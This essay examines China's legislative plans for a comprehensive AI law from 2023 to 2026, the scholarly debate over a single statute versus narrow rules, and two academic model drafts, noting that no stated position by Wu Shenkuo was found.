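# Wu Shenkuo on a comprehensive artificial intelligence law for China

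## Wu Shenkuo and the AI law on China's legislative plans

Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese scholar of cyber law at Beijing Normal University who comments publicly on technology legislation. No institutional page found so far confirms his exact title or any role in advising on or drafting an AI law. The official plans list ministries as drafters, not individual scholars. For now, his remarks are best treated as the opinion of an outside academic.

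A comprehensive AI law would be a single national statute with general rules for AI across sectors. As of early December 2026, China does not have one and governs AI through narrower rules, such as those for generative AI services. The government has promised work on more general legislation in its yearly legislative plans since 2023, but the promises have changed from year to year, and commentators have often overstated them.

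### Ranks of law, and the route a bill takes

Statutes (法律) rank below China's constitution and above all other legislation. The National People's Congress (NPC) passes some of them at its yearly full session, and its Standing Committee passes most of the rest between sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations (行政法规), which rank below statutes. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below State Council regulations. Provincial and city congresses pass local regulations (地方性法规), which apply only in their own territory and rank below statutes and State Council regulations.

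Most rules written specifically for AI rank low in China's legal hierarchy. The cyberspace regulator's provisions on recommendation algorithms are departmental rules. Shenzhen passed the first local regulation on the AI industry, and other places have followed. *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026), published in the weekly magazine *Outlook* in October 2026, described local AI legislation as scouting the way for later safety rules.

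Zhong (钟, 2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, quoted the lawyer Zeng Lin on how courts can use the generative AI measures that seven agencies issued in 2023. Zeng explained that because the measures are departmental rules, a judge can cite them when reasoning about a company's duty of care or industry standards, but cannot base a finding of copyright infringement directly on them. For that, Zeng looked to a revised copyright law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

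In its circular for 2025, the General Office of the State Council (国务院办公厅, 2025) described the early stages a State Council bill goes through before a vote. A ministry drafts the text and consults every other department whose duties it affects. If the bill changes the division of powers between departments, creates licences, or needs public money or tax breaks, the ministry must get the consent of the bodies responsible for those matters. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft and can send it back. A general AI law would probably need several of these consents, since it would have to settle which agency supervises what.

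The State Council's executive meeting then takes up the bill. On 21 May 2026, for example, the meeting provisionally approved a revision of the central bank law for submission to the Standing Committee, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026). Feng (2023) noted in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* that the Standing Committee normally reviews a new law three times before a vote, and more if serious disagreements remain.

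Bills can also start inside the legislature. The Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, its permanent drafting and research staff, had begun work on a patriotic education law by late 2022, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). So the State Council's plans, where the AI law first appeared by name, do not cover every bill in preparation.

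### A named draft law, 2023 and 2024

The State Council (2023) released its 2023 work plan on 6 June. Its plans sort bills into two grades. In the annex, the State Council (国务院, 2023) numbered 17 bills that it intended to submit to the Standing Committee and named a drafting body for each. It then listed 34 preparatory items, which it was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), in a single sentence with no drafting bodies or dates. The draft AI law (人工智能法草案) was twenty-fifth in this second list, between a broadcasting law and a pharmacists law.

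Much of the press missed the distinction. On 8 June, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said that a draft "will be submitted" for review that year. Feng, in the *South China Morning Post*, expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year and counted it among "more than 50 measures" up for review. That count apparently combined the 17 measures in one grade with the 34 in the other, which may explain the error. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more careful and reported that the timeline remained unclear.

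The Standing Committee's own plan, published on 29 May 2023, would have been a useful check. It scheduled 35 projects for review and added 25 "backup" projects, the legislature's equivalent of preparatory items. Neither group included a new AI law. NPC Observer described backup projects as bills that will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come up that year. Priorities can shift, and a revision of the counterespionage law had recently moved ahead of other bills.

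Later plans support this description. Allowing for changes of title, ten of the State Council's 34 preparatory items of 2023 had moved up to its numbered list by 2025, and thirteen were still preparatory. The remaining eleven, including the AI law, were on neither list. Absence from both lists proves little by itself, because bills also drop off once they reach the legislature.

Individual projects advanced at very different speeds. The national development planning law was preparatory in 2023, headed the numbered list in 2025, and had passed by the time the 2026 plans came out. The telecommunications law was preparatory in 2023 and is still preparatory in the 2026 plans of both the State Council and the Standing Committee. A place among the preparatory items shows that officials want a law at some point, but it is a poor guide to when the law will pass.

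The numbered list is a much better guide. ADVANT Nctm counted only four of the 16 bills on the 2025 list as still pending a year later. Comparing the two State Council lists directly gives five (on finance, tendering, the central bank, water and road traffic), and some of the others were still under review in the Standing Committee. By either count, most of the numbered bills had left the State Council within about a year. None of the plans from 2023 to 2026 included the AI law on a numbered list.

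The State Council issued its 2024 plan on 9 May (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the draft AI law was again a preparatory item. The earlier misreading also recurred. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a tracker entry by the law firm Akin Gump, states that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024. The entry is dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the plan came out, and also covers one of the unofficial bills that scholars have written.

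Wang Hongyu, director of the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a better indication of the pace that July, telling a conference in Beijing that AI legislation should be inclusive, prudent and phased. According to Geopolitechs, Wang wanted to start by extending existing law, through legal or judicial interpretation, to problems such as the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council could be authorized to legislate for particular applications, as had happened with connected vehicles. Short, narrow laws or amendments to existing ones would address urgent problems, and a general AI law would deal with the basic issues common to the whole field.

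Wang also warned that China could lose its competitive position if it pursued safety excessively. The newsletter's author concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years. That forecast has held so far, and the two-year mark passed in July 2026.

### The name disappears in 2025

The 2025 plan came out in mid-May. The text the General Office published lists no AI law among its 16 numbered bills or 25 preparatory ones. The only remaining mention is a short sentence at the end of the paragraph on science, education and culture, "推进人工智能健康发展立法工作" ("advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI"). Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not moved up the list of priorities, which understates the change.

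"Legislative work" can cover a statute, a State Council regulation, a set of amendments, or several of these at once. The same circular used a similar phrase for overseas investment ("advance legislation on outbound investment"), and that project appeared in the 2026 plan as a State Council regulation, with no bill for the legislature. The 2025 wording allowed the same outcome for AI.

The published circular, however, carries a notice that the text has been abridged, so the full plan may have contained more. It also included an instruction for departments to keep studying projects that had not made the plan. The disappearance of the name is therefore weak evidence that officials had given up on a law, but fairly good evidence that they no longer wanted to commit publicly to a bill with that title.

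### "Comprehensive legislation" in 2026

The official language became firmer during the spring of 2026. In its annual work report in March, the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on legislation in AI and other sectors, as CGTN (2026) reported. On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee published their legislative plans for the year.

The State Council now promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. It also promised better legislation on important uses of AI and on what it called common elements, including data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security. The 2025 wording, "advance", had become "accelerate", and the word "comprehensive" suggested general AI legislation for the first time since 2024.

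In the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), there is still no AI law among the 14 bills for submission or the 28 preparatory bills. The promise appears in the introductory text, with no title, drafting body or date. This is formally a weaker commitment than the State Council made in 2023, when it named a draft AI law and put it on its legislative agenda.

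The Standing Committee decides when a bill comes up. Its Council of Chairpersons, the small group that steers its business, approved the committee's legislative plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The NPC Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and AI is in neither group. AI comes at the very end of the preparatory items, which consist of 22 named laws to make or amend, followed by several subjects with no named law attached: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online violence, and the healthy development of AI.

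The plan calls for "relevant parties" (有关方面) to press ahead with research and drafting for these projects, and for the committee to arrange review "as circumstances allow" (视情). It does not identify who is responsible for the drafting. The committee has not committed to reviewing any of these projects in 2026 or any later year, so the absence of a bill would not breach the plan.

The AI project on the Standing Committee's list still makes a statute the more likely form for the "comprehensive legislation" in the State Council's plan, because the Standing Committee passes statutes and does not handle State Council regulations. In the *Legal Daily* (法治日报, 2026) interview *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the two plans together as a sign that AI legislation was moving forward, but classed the Standing Committee's entry as preparatory.

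The committee can also move faster, because its plan allows it to schedule unlisted bills "at an appropriate time" where Party decisions require them. These include decisions on developing "new productive forces", a policy term for growth driven by advanced technology, which would cover an AI bill. But AI does not seem to have been a top priority in May. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the state news agency's English summary of both plans, mentions road traffic, teachers and childcare, but not AI.

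### The position in late 2026

The Ministry of Justice has spoken on the subject twice since the plans came out, without giving a date either time. On 27 May 2026 the vice-minister Wu Zeng (武增, whose surname is a different character from Wu Shenkuo's) presented the government's legislative work at a press conference. Ji (冀, 2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, reported the vice-minister as saying that the government would speed up the study and advancement of comprehensive AI legislation, alongside legislation on the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. The word "study" (研究) does not appear in the corresponding phrase of the State Council's plan. The vice-minister may have used it only out of habit, but it hardly suggests a bill close to completion.

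The November statement carries less weight. Yang Xiangbin, who heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services, called for progress on "AI-related legislation" at a conference on international commercial law, as Chen (陈, 2026) reported in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*. Yang also spoke of a law on international judicial assistance and of matching international trade rules. These remarks express general support for legislation from an official whose bureau deals with legal services, and they give no information about the progress of a particular bill.

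Neither official mentioned a published draft, and no official text of an AI law is known. A draft could well be circulating among ministries, since the early stages of drafting are not public. But bills close to submission tend to become publicly visible. A consultation draft of the revised water law appeared on 30 April 2026, and the central bank law went through the executive meeting three weeks later. Neither step has been reported for an AI bill. Bills normally go through three reviews, so the legislature would have to set aside almost all of its usual procedure to pass a comprehensive AI law before the end of 2026.

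## Whether and when to enact one AI law: Wu's statements and the debate

A dozen searches under 吴沈括 and "Wu Shenkuo" found no article, interview or comment in which Wu says whether China should enact a comprehensive AI law, what form it should take, or whether it should wait for narrower rules. Wu may well have discussed the subject somewhere that the searches did not reach.

Statements by two other people whose surname is written "Wu" in English could be mistaken for Wu Shenkuo's. Vice-minister Wu Zeng spoke for the government in May 2026, and Zhong quoted Wu Xuan (吴玄) of Shanghai Normal University in October 2026 on the legality of training data. An English summary that mentions only "Professor Wu" could mean Wu Xuan.

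Colleagues' opinions are no better a guide to Wu's position. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024) is a symposium on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. In their note, the editors called faster legislation the mainstream view among scholars, but added that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Wu is not among the eight contributors, and even if he shared the mainstream view, that would show little about what kind of law he wanted.

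Someone can call for faster legislation without wanting a single statute, or want a single statute but accept waiting years for it. In December 2025, the legal scholar Shi Jianzhong called for AI legislation to advance. According to Zhong, Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, proposed during the 2026 annual session that it advance "steadily". Neither phrase establishes what form the law should take or where it should come in the order of legislation.

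### The case for a single law

Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the most direct argument for a dedicated statute. As Wang Yi (王怡, 2026) put it in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, China's rules on AI are scattered across different branches of law with no core purpose to hold them together, so some matters go unregulated while others come under several sets of rules. Zhong likewise warned that legislation in which each department looks after its own patch easily leaves gaps. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

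1. The risks of AI cut across industries and across the remits of government departments.
2. Departments that write rules separately leave some of those risks uncovered and regulate others twice.
3. A single statute would close the gaps and remove the overlaps better than a set of narrower measures would.
4. So China should enact one AI law.

Few people in the debate dispute the first premise. The second is harder to assess, because a new kind of case does not always reveal a gap in the law. In April 2026, for example, Chinese media reported that a company had turned a former employee into an AI "digital human" that carried on working. Wu Xuan told Zhong that a voiceprint, a face or a distinctive way of speaking is already protected personal information if it identifies someone, and that a company needs the person's consent to collect it. In 2025, police also used existing law to penalise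 a supplier of training data that had processed faces and other sensitive biometric information without the required impact assessment.

Zhi Zhenfeng, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes this point more generally. In the July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily* (法治日报), he said that the civil code and the criminal law already provide an overall framework for AI, and that the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information add more specific rules.

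Liability for what a model produces is a better example of a real gap. In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would generate images of soldiers with tattoos, cigarettes and revealing clothes. Internet platforms have traditionally escaped liability for users' content by arguing that their technology is neutral. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Zhong that this defence does not easily apply to AI developers, because they shape the output when they choose training data, design the model and filter its responses. The same question arises for chatbots, image generators and medical assistants, which makes it attractive to answer it once in a general law.

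Even so, the third premise does not follow. Legislators could settle liability in the civil code or through judicial interpretation, and deal with training data by amending copyright law. Zhi wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to rank above departmental rules, to strengthen their authority and enforcement. That is a good reason to legislate above the ministry level, but a State Council regulation or several separate statutes would also do this.

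The overlaps between departments are a stronger reason for one law than the gaps are. Agencies can issue rules jointly, as seven of them did for generative AI in 2023, but a joint measure can include only what every signatory accepts. A statute, even a short one, can impose a division of work on all the agencies.

Wang Yi also wants the law to have a single purpose, building trust. In Wang's account, lawmakers have been trading efficiency, safety and innovation off against one another, with the European Union raising barriers for small companies and the United States tolerating data abuse and discrimination. Trust would be the aim that unites the three. This seems more convincing as a statement of purpose than as a way out of the trade-off, since a small company still has to pay for a safety assessment, even though it may well increase public trust in the product.

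Several NPC deputies also support a dedicated law. On 17 June 2025, about a month after the State Council's plan stopped mentioning the draft law by name, *Legal Daily* ran a front-page report on their proposals to draft one, as Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* noted. The proposals have not put a bill on the agenda.

The most general objection appears in *中國人工智能立法*, a 2026 essay in the Hong Kong bimonthly *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀). The essay attributes demands for early, strict and comprehensive regulation to public anxiety about risk. It argues that people who make these demands treat very different risks as if they would all arrive together, and treat AI as uniform, although systems differ in capability, stage of development and use. A law built around a list of risks could therefore fit the technology badly. The essay recommends matching regulation to what a system can do, how much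 intelligence it has to direct those abilities, and the task it performs.

That objection is serious for a strict code but much weaker for a single law as such, because a short statute could leave the differences between systems to later rules. The essay assumes that China will move towards drafting a law and discusses what overall approach should guide it.

### A short framework or a detailed code

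In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of China University of Political Science and Law proposed a short law in the style of "general provisions" (总则式), the opening part of a Chinese code, which sets out the principles common to the later parts. Legislators would fill in the system step by step. Zhang's main reason was that the technology's direction was uncertain, and a law of principles is less likely to need rewriting when the technology changes.

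Zhi worries that this kind of law, by trying to cover everything, may end up as empty principle. A small example is the article on AI that the legislature was preparing to add to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, told reporters that the article would support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, promote AI infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision (CCTV News (央视新闻), 2025, *网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容*). His summary covers most of the subjects that a general AI law would open with but mentions no specific duty for companies, and an AI law made up of forty such articles would change very little.

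Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a way around this problem, telling *Legal Daily* that legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers. An "issue framework" would guide or require everyone in the industry to attend to certain social values and rights. A "governance framework" would set out who decides each kind of question, with what responsibilities and by what procedure.

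The governance layer could have real effects even in a short law. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the health authority and the internet regulator would know which of them leads the investigation, and the company would know which procedure applies. The law would not have to define a medical chatbot or prescribe how to test one. It would also directly address the duplicate regulation that Wang Yi complains about.

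Changing the division of powers requires other bodies' consent, so the most useful part of Dai's framework might also be the hardest to negotiate. A law that only stated principles would be easier to pass but would do less.

Other scholars want more detail from the start. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (徐伟、张丽梅, 2024), in *人工智能立法*, draw on the European Union's AI Act and recommend a general part followed by specific ones (总—分), so that one system would contain both common principles and rules for particular uses. They list five weaknesses in current AI legislation: unclear aims, an incomplete structure, uncertainty about who regulates, rigid methods and gaps in jurisdiction. A statement of principles alone would do little to fix the last three.

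The specific parts of a law become outdated faster than the general ones, however. Xu and Zhang would adjust regulation to the setting as circumstances change. They also propose a clear safety baseline, so that security is not interpreted so broadly that it hampers industry. But if the rules for particular uses have to change often, it is not obvious why they should be in the statute, since ministries can amend their own rules much more quickly.

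Officials have not publicly chosen between these forms. Vice-minister of justice Li Mingzheng promised in November 2025 that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI, China Daily reported. Either a framework or a code could draw such lines. On balance, a short law with strong governance provisions seems the better candidate, mainly because governance is hardest to establish through narrower rules. It is unknown whether Wu would agree.

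### Before or after narrower rules

China already has rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, so any general law passed now will come after them. The remaining disagreement is over how many more narrow rules should come before it. If Wu said that a general law should "come first", it would therefore mean something different in early 2023 than in late 2026.

The narrow approach, known as "small-incision" legislation (小切口), uses short laws or amendments aimed at one defined problem. It is often paired with the slogan "small, fast and flexible" (小快灵). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practitioners, calls it a defining feature of Chinese AI regulation. According to the guide, officials add rules for particular technologies, uses and new risks as the technology develops.

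The method is also used outside AI. At the May 2026 press conference, according to Ji, vice-minister Wu Zeng credited it with a quick amendment of the food safety law and with regulations on supplying cruise ships in port. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law shows how the method can be used for AI provisions too. The Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, and the drafters had added the AI article by 23 October, a pace that a separate AI law could hardly have matched. By that date, Wang Xiang was also describing the changes to the liability rules as a "small incision".

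Zhi makes three arguments for continuing in this way. Zhi says that narrow rules have so far worked on problems such as algorithms, generative AI and the misuse of facial recognition. Industries also use AI so differently that rules for each field can be more precise than a general law. Finally, court cases, local regulations and experimental legislation will provide the experience that a national law needs. Zhi concludes that China should legislate field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe.

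The second claim is the strongest, at least against a detailed code. The first needs some caution, because a narrow rule can be written quickly and still take a long time to work. Zhong reported in October 2026 that many AI-made videos, posts and livestreams still carried no label, more than a year after the labelling rules took effect. That may be more a failure of enforcement than of design, and a general law would face the same difficulty.

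Zhi would judge whether the time is right for a general law by how well lawmakers understand three things: how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules and their enforcement work. All three are worth knowing before legislating, but they are too loose as tests of timing because none has a threshold. An opponent of a general law could say every year that understanding was still incomplete. Lawmakers may never understand AI's development well enough while the technology keeps changing this fast. The third test is more useful because regulators could publish what they have learned from enforcing existing rules. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include data, liability and raising some rules to a higher rank, but not the unified law.

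Yao Xu of Fudan University puts more weight on the time it takes to understand a new technology. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao argued for "moving fast in small steps" and suggested that the broader implications of many new things take perhaps ten years to become visible. Ten years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would be 2032. Yao offered the figure only as an illustration, but a general law on that timescale would arrive after AI had spread through most of the economy.

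Several experts raised with Zhong what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, intervention is relatively easy, but nobody can foresee the risks well. By the time the risks are clear, the technology has spread and is harder to regulate. The dilemma gives no general answer on when to legislate. Those who want a law soon can point to the growing difficulty of regulation, and those who want to wait can point to how little is known about the risks.

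Supporters of small steps can reply that each narrow rule is itself an early intervention, which a ministry can easily revise if it turns out to be wrong. This answers the dilemma reasonably well for any single risk, but less well for the system as a whole. As the rules accumulate, companies build their compliance departments around them and agencies get used to the powers the rules give them, so a later law that rearranged those powers would probably meet more resistance. This is perhaps the best argument for settling the division of powers early and leaving the detailed rules for later.

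In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present two case studies that support the gradual route. They found that, in autonomous driving and financial AI, China moved from local pilot projects towards national standards, managing risks along the way through data governance and public safety measures. Both fields suit this approach, though, because a city can confine test cars to certain roads and banks already have their own regulator. A general-purpose model is available everywhere at once and serves thousands of uses, so a local trial is much less informative. Local regulation can still test public funding, data sharing or duties on local companies.

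The legislature's staff have leaned towards a gradual approach for at least two years. Wang Hongyu, who set out a phased plan in July 2024, returned to the subject in a 2026 article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported some new priorities but broad continuity with earlier thinking. MLex describes Wang as a division chief in the Commission's research office, not as its director, so the article is better evidence of how staff there think than of what the Commission has decided.

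The Ministry of Justice treats the two approaches as compatible. Wu Zeng praised small incisions and promised comprehensive AI legislation at the same press conference. Between 2021 and 2025, by Wu Zeng's count, the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, which suggests that small incisions are easier to deliver.

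## The drafts written by scholars

Two groups of Chinese academics have each written a complete bill for a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, leads the team that wrote the Model Law (人工智能示范法). The Model Law first appeared in August 2023, two months after the State Council put a draft AI law on its work plan. In March 2024 Zhang Linghan and six other drafters released a second bill, the Scholars' Draft (学者建议稿). Neither has legal force, and there is no sign that the ministries have adopted either as their working text.

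### What a scholars' draft is for

Scholars write such bills to give legislators something to work from. Their influence varies widely, as Graham Webster explained in his introduction to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Some drafts feed directly into legislative work and visibly influence the official text that the legislature later publishes for comment. Others have little effect. For example, a government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on personal information protection. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the official effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft's content is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

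Wang and colleagues cite the same history as an example of experts substantially shaping Chinese legislation. Both accounts may be right, since scholars can influence how officials think about a problem even if none of the articles they draft become law. But a prediction of the 2021 law based on the 2005 draft would have been badly wrong.

The AI drafts are easy to mistake for official texts because they imitate the form of a statute, including the opening reference to the constitution. The Scholars' Draft is a proposal by seven academics and researchers, but the English translation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), published by a Georgetown University research centre, introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". The explanation that came with the first Model Law said only that the text was meant as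 a reference for legislative work and that a version 2.0 would probably follow.

MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the people who drafted version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. The drafts are therefore decent evidence of which ideas officials have likely heard, but not of which ones they have accepted.

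### Scope and regulator

Version 1.0 of the Model Law, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles, and the Scholars' Draft has 96. The two drafts have nearly the same scope, set out in Article 2 of each. Both would cover the development, provision and use of AI in mainland China, as well as activities abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its people and organisations.

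The drafts differ over exceptions. Version 1.0 has none for research or open-source software. Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

Han Xuzhi, one of the seven drafters, defended these exclusions in the 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun and colleagues. Han argued that if the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, so the law should cover only development that leads to a product or service. Han also argued that people who release an open-source model have little practical control over what others do with it. This is a good reason not to hold them liable for others' misuse, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing the model before release.

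Version 1.0 makes the clearer choice of regulator. Article 12 puts a new National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI, with other departments cooperating. Zhou Hui wrote in the symposium that version 2.0 also has a single lead authority, to avoid "nine dragons managing the water" (九龙治水), a Chinese idiom for overlapping authorities.

The Scholars' Draft leaves existing departments to supervise their own fields (Articles 59 and 60) and places a national coordination mechanism above them (Article 58). Cheng Ying, another of its drafters, pointed to a British white paper which found that general-purpose models span too many fields for any one regulator's remit, and wanted the law to leave room for later institutional reform. The same finding could equally support a new office, since a coordination mechanism does not settle which regulator should lead, and a model that belongs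 to no ministry's field may otherwise have none willing to do so.

### Licences, registration and extra duties

The Model Law's main tool is a negative list (负面清单) of AI products and services that require a permit. Under Article 23 of version 1.0, the AI Office draws up the list and updates it periodically. Article 24 requires the permit before research and development begins. Applicants must be legal persons established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and they need specialist staff, safety controls and an emergency plan (Article 25). Providers of products and services outside the list only have to file their details and a safety self-assessment with the authorities within ten working days of launch (Article 44).

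Version 2.0, which the team released on 16 April 2024, kept the list but eased the filing requirement. According to Zhou Hui, only providers above a certain number of users have to file, and companies doing research and development outside the list do not.

The Scholars' Draft has no negative list. Developers and providers need a licence only where some other statute or State Council regulation requires one (Article 49). The extra duties fall on "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

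- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many purposes, once they reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- anything else that statutes or State Council regulations add.

The authorities decide which systems count as critical AI (Article 62), and a provider must register within seven working days of being notified (Article 53). Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security unit, name a responsible person, assess the risks at least once a year, disclose them to users and prepare an emergency plan (Articles 52 and 54 to 56). Zhang Linghan defended this system by arguing that it spares ordinary developers. Zhang called China a "leading chaser" in AI and argued that the law should therefore leave companies some room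 for error.

Version 1.0 subjects foundation models to more outside scrutiny. Article 43 requires their developers to publish a social responsibility report every year, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and establish an independent body, made up mainly of external members, to supervise development. But the article sets no size threshold and the bill does not define a foundation model, so even a small company with a modest model might need such a body.

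Wang and colleagues describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and favourable to innovation. This contrast is fair on licensing but does not hold throughout. Both drafts have chapters on state support for AI, provide for supervised trials with lighter liability, and reduce penalties for companies with good compliance systems. The maximum fine is slightly higher in the Scholars' Draft, at 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover (Article 82), compared with 50 million yuan or 4 percent in version 1.0 of the Model Law (Article 61).

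### Who pays for harm

Article 66 of version 1.0 applies a single rule to all AI. A developer or provider that has failed in its duties under the law must compensate anyone whose personal rights its system harms, unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

Article 85 of the Scholars' Draft sets two liability rules. A provider of ordinary AI is liable if it has failed in its duties. A provider of critical AI is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault, and the victim does not have to show a breach of the law first. On this wording, the supposedly lighter draft would be harsher on the most important systems. Wang and colleagues say the burden of proof falls on developers, but the article mentions only providers.

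Two further articles limit companies' liability for other people's conduct. Article 87 is a "safe harbour" like the one that protects internet platforms. When a rights holder reports an infringement, the provider must pass on the notice and act in good time, or it shares liability for the additional damage. Under Article 90, liability for a product built on a foundation model falls on whoever develops, provides or uses that product. The foundation model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing. Cheng Ying argued that existing rules tend to place responsibility on service providers, who often have little control over the underlying model.

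### One model under each draft

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large general-purpose model, keeps the weights private, and offers it as a chatbot with tens of millions of users. A medical software firm then builds a diagnostic tool on the model.

Under version 1.0, the obligations of a company developing large general-purpose models depend mostly on the negative list, which does not yet exist. If such models are on the list, the developer needs a permit before it starts training one. The AI Office has up to 55 days to decide after accepting a complete application. The application must include a safety assessment report (Article 26), which is difficult to write for an untrained model. The developer must apply again whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29). A developer that releases a new model every few months could have to apply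 several times a year.

If such models are not on the list, the company can launch first and file afterwards. Version 2.0 would presumably still require filing, because tens of millions of users should be above any sensible threshold. Version 1.0 would require an external supervisory body, a yearly report and an audit at least every two years, whether or not the models are on the list.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could train and launch the model without a special AI licence. It would have to assess the risks beforehand (Article 42), and the regulators would then probably designate the model as critical because of its size and use. Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure safety through "value alignment", making models act in accordance with human values, and to report regular safety assessments to the authorities. This article would apply regardless of the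 model's size, since the draft defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that works in multiple fields.

If the diagnostic tool breaks the law and a patient suffers harm, the Scholars' Draft would normally hold the software firm liable, and the model company only if it knew or should have known. If the chatbot itself had given the patient the bad advice, the model company would have to prove that it was not at fault. Version 1.0 has no separate rule for derived products, so the patient could pursue either company for its own failures.

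If the company instead gives the model away as open-source software, Article 95 exempts the model from the Scholars' Draft entirely, even if it is large enough to count as critical AI. This is the most serious gap in that draft. Version 2.0 of the Model Law is more cautious. Zhou Hui says it reduces liability for free and open-source AI under certain conditions, rather than granting a full exemption.

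### Criticisms, replies and later versions

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation of version 1.0, broadly favoured the draft in the DigiChina forum and welcomed its provisions on foundation models and human control. His main criticism was that it did not specify how regulators would develop the negative list, or how the list related to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Whether the law struck the right balance would depend on what went on the list.

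This criticism seems right, and the criteria the draft does give add to the problem. Under Article 23, the AI Office must consider a system's economic and social importance and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or misused it. A system that discriminates against job applicants while working as its owner intended does not obviously meet these criteria. Article 61 of the Scholars' Draft has a better test, which refers simply to the harm that AI may cause.

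Zhou Hui answered part of the criticism when explaining version 2.0. Zhou Hui wrote that the drafters chose a negative list over graded risk classes because unclear grading standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. A published list is easier to plan around, and Article 73 of version 1.0 requires publication at least six months before the law takes effect. Until the list is published, however, companies would know no more than they would under a grading system.

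The Scholars' Draft has much the same weakness, because it gives no figures for the "certain level" at which a foundation model becomes critical. Zhang Linghan argues that this keeps the law current by letting regulators adjust the standards as the technology changes. That is reasonable for computing thresholds, which quickly become outdated, but it also means that legislators could pass either bill without deciding which companies would bear its heaviest duties.

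Members of the Scholars' Draft team also disagree with one another about how much detail belongs in the law. Zheng Zhifeng, another of the seven, presented the draft's nine articles on particular uses, from courts to self-driving cars, as guidance for future laws in those fields. Cheng Ying preferred to leave matters such as road testing and liability for medical AI to industry legislation, although the draft has an article on each field. Cheng also called for simpler filing and lighter duties for small companies. The draft offers them help with computing power and public data, but not simpler filing or lighter duties.

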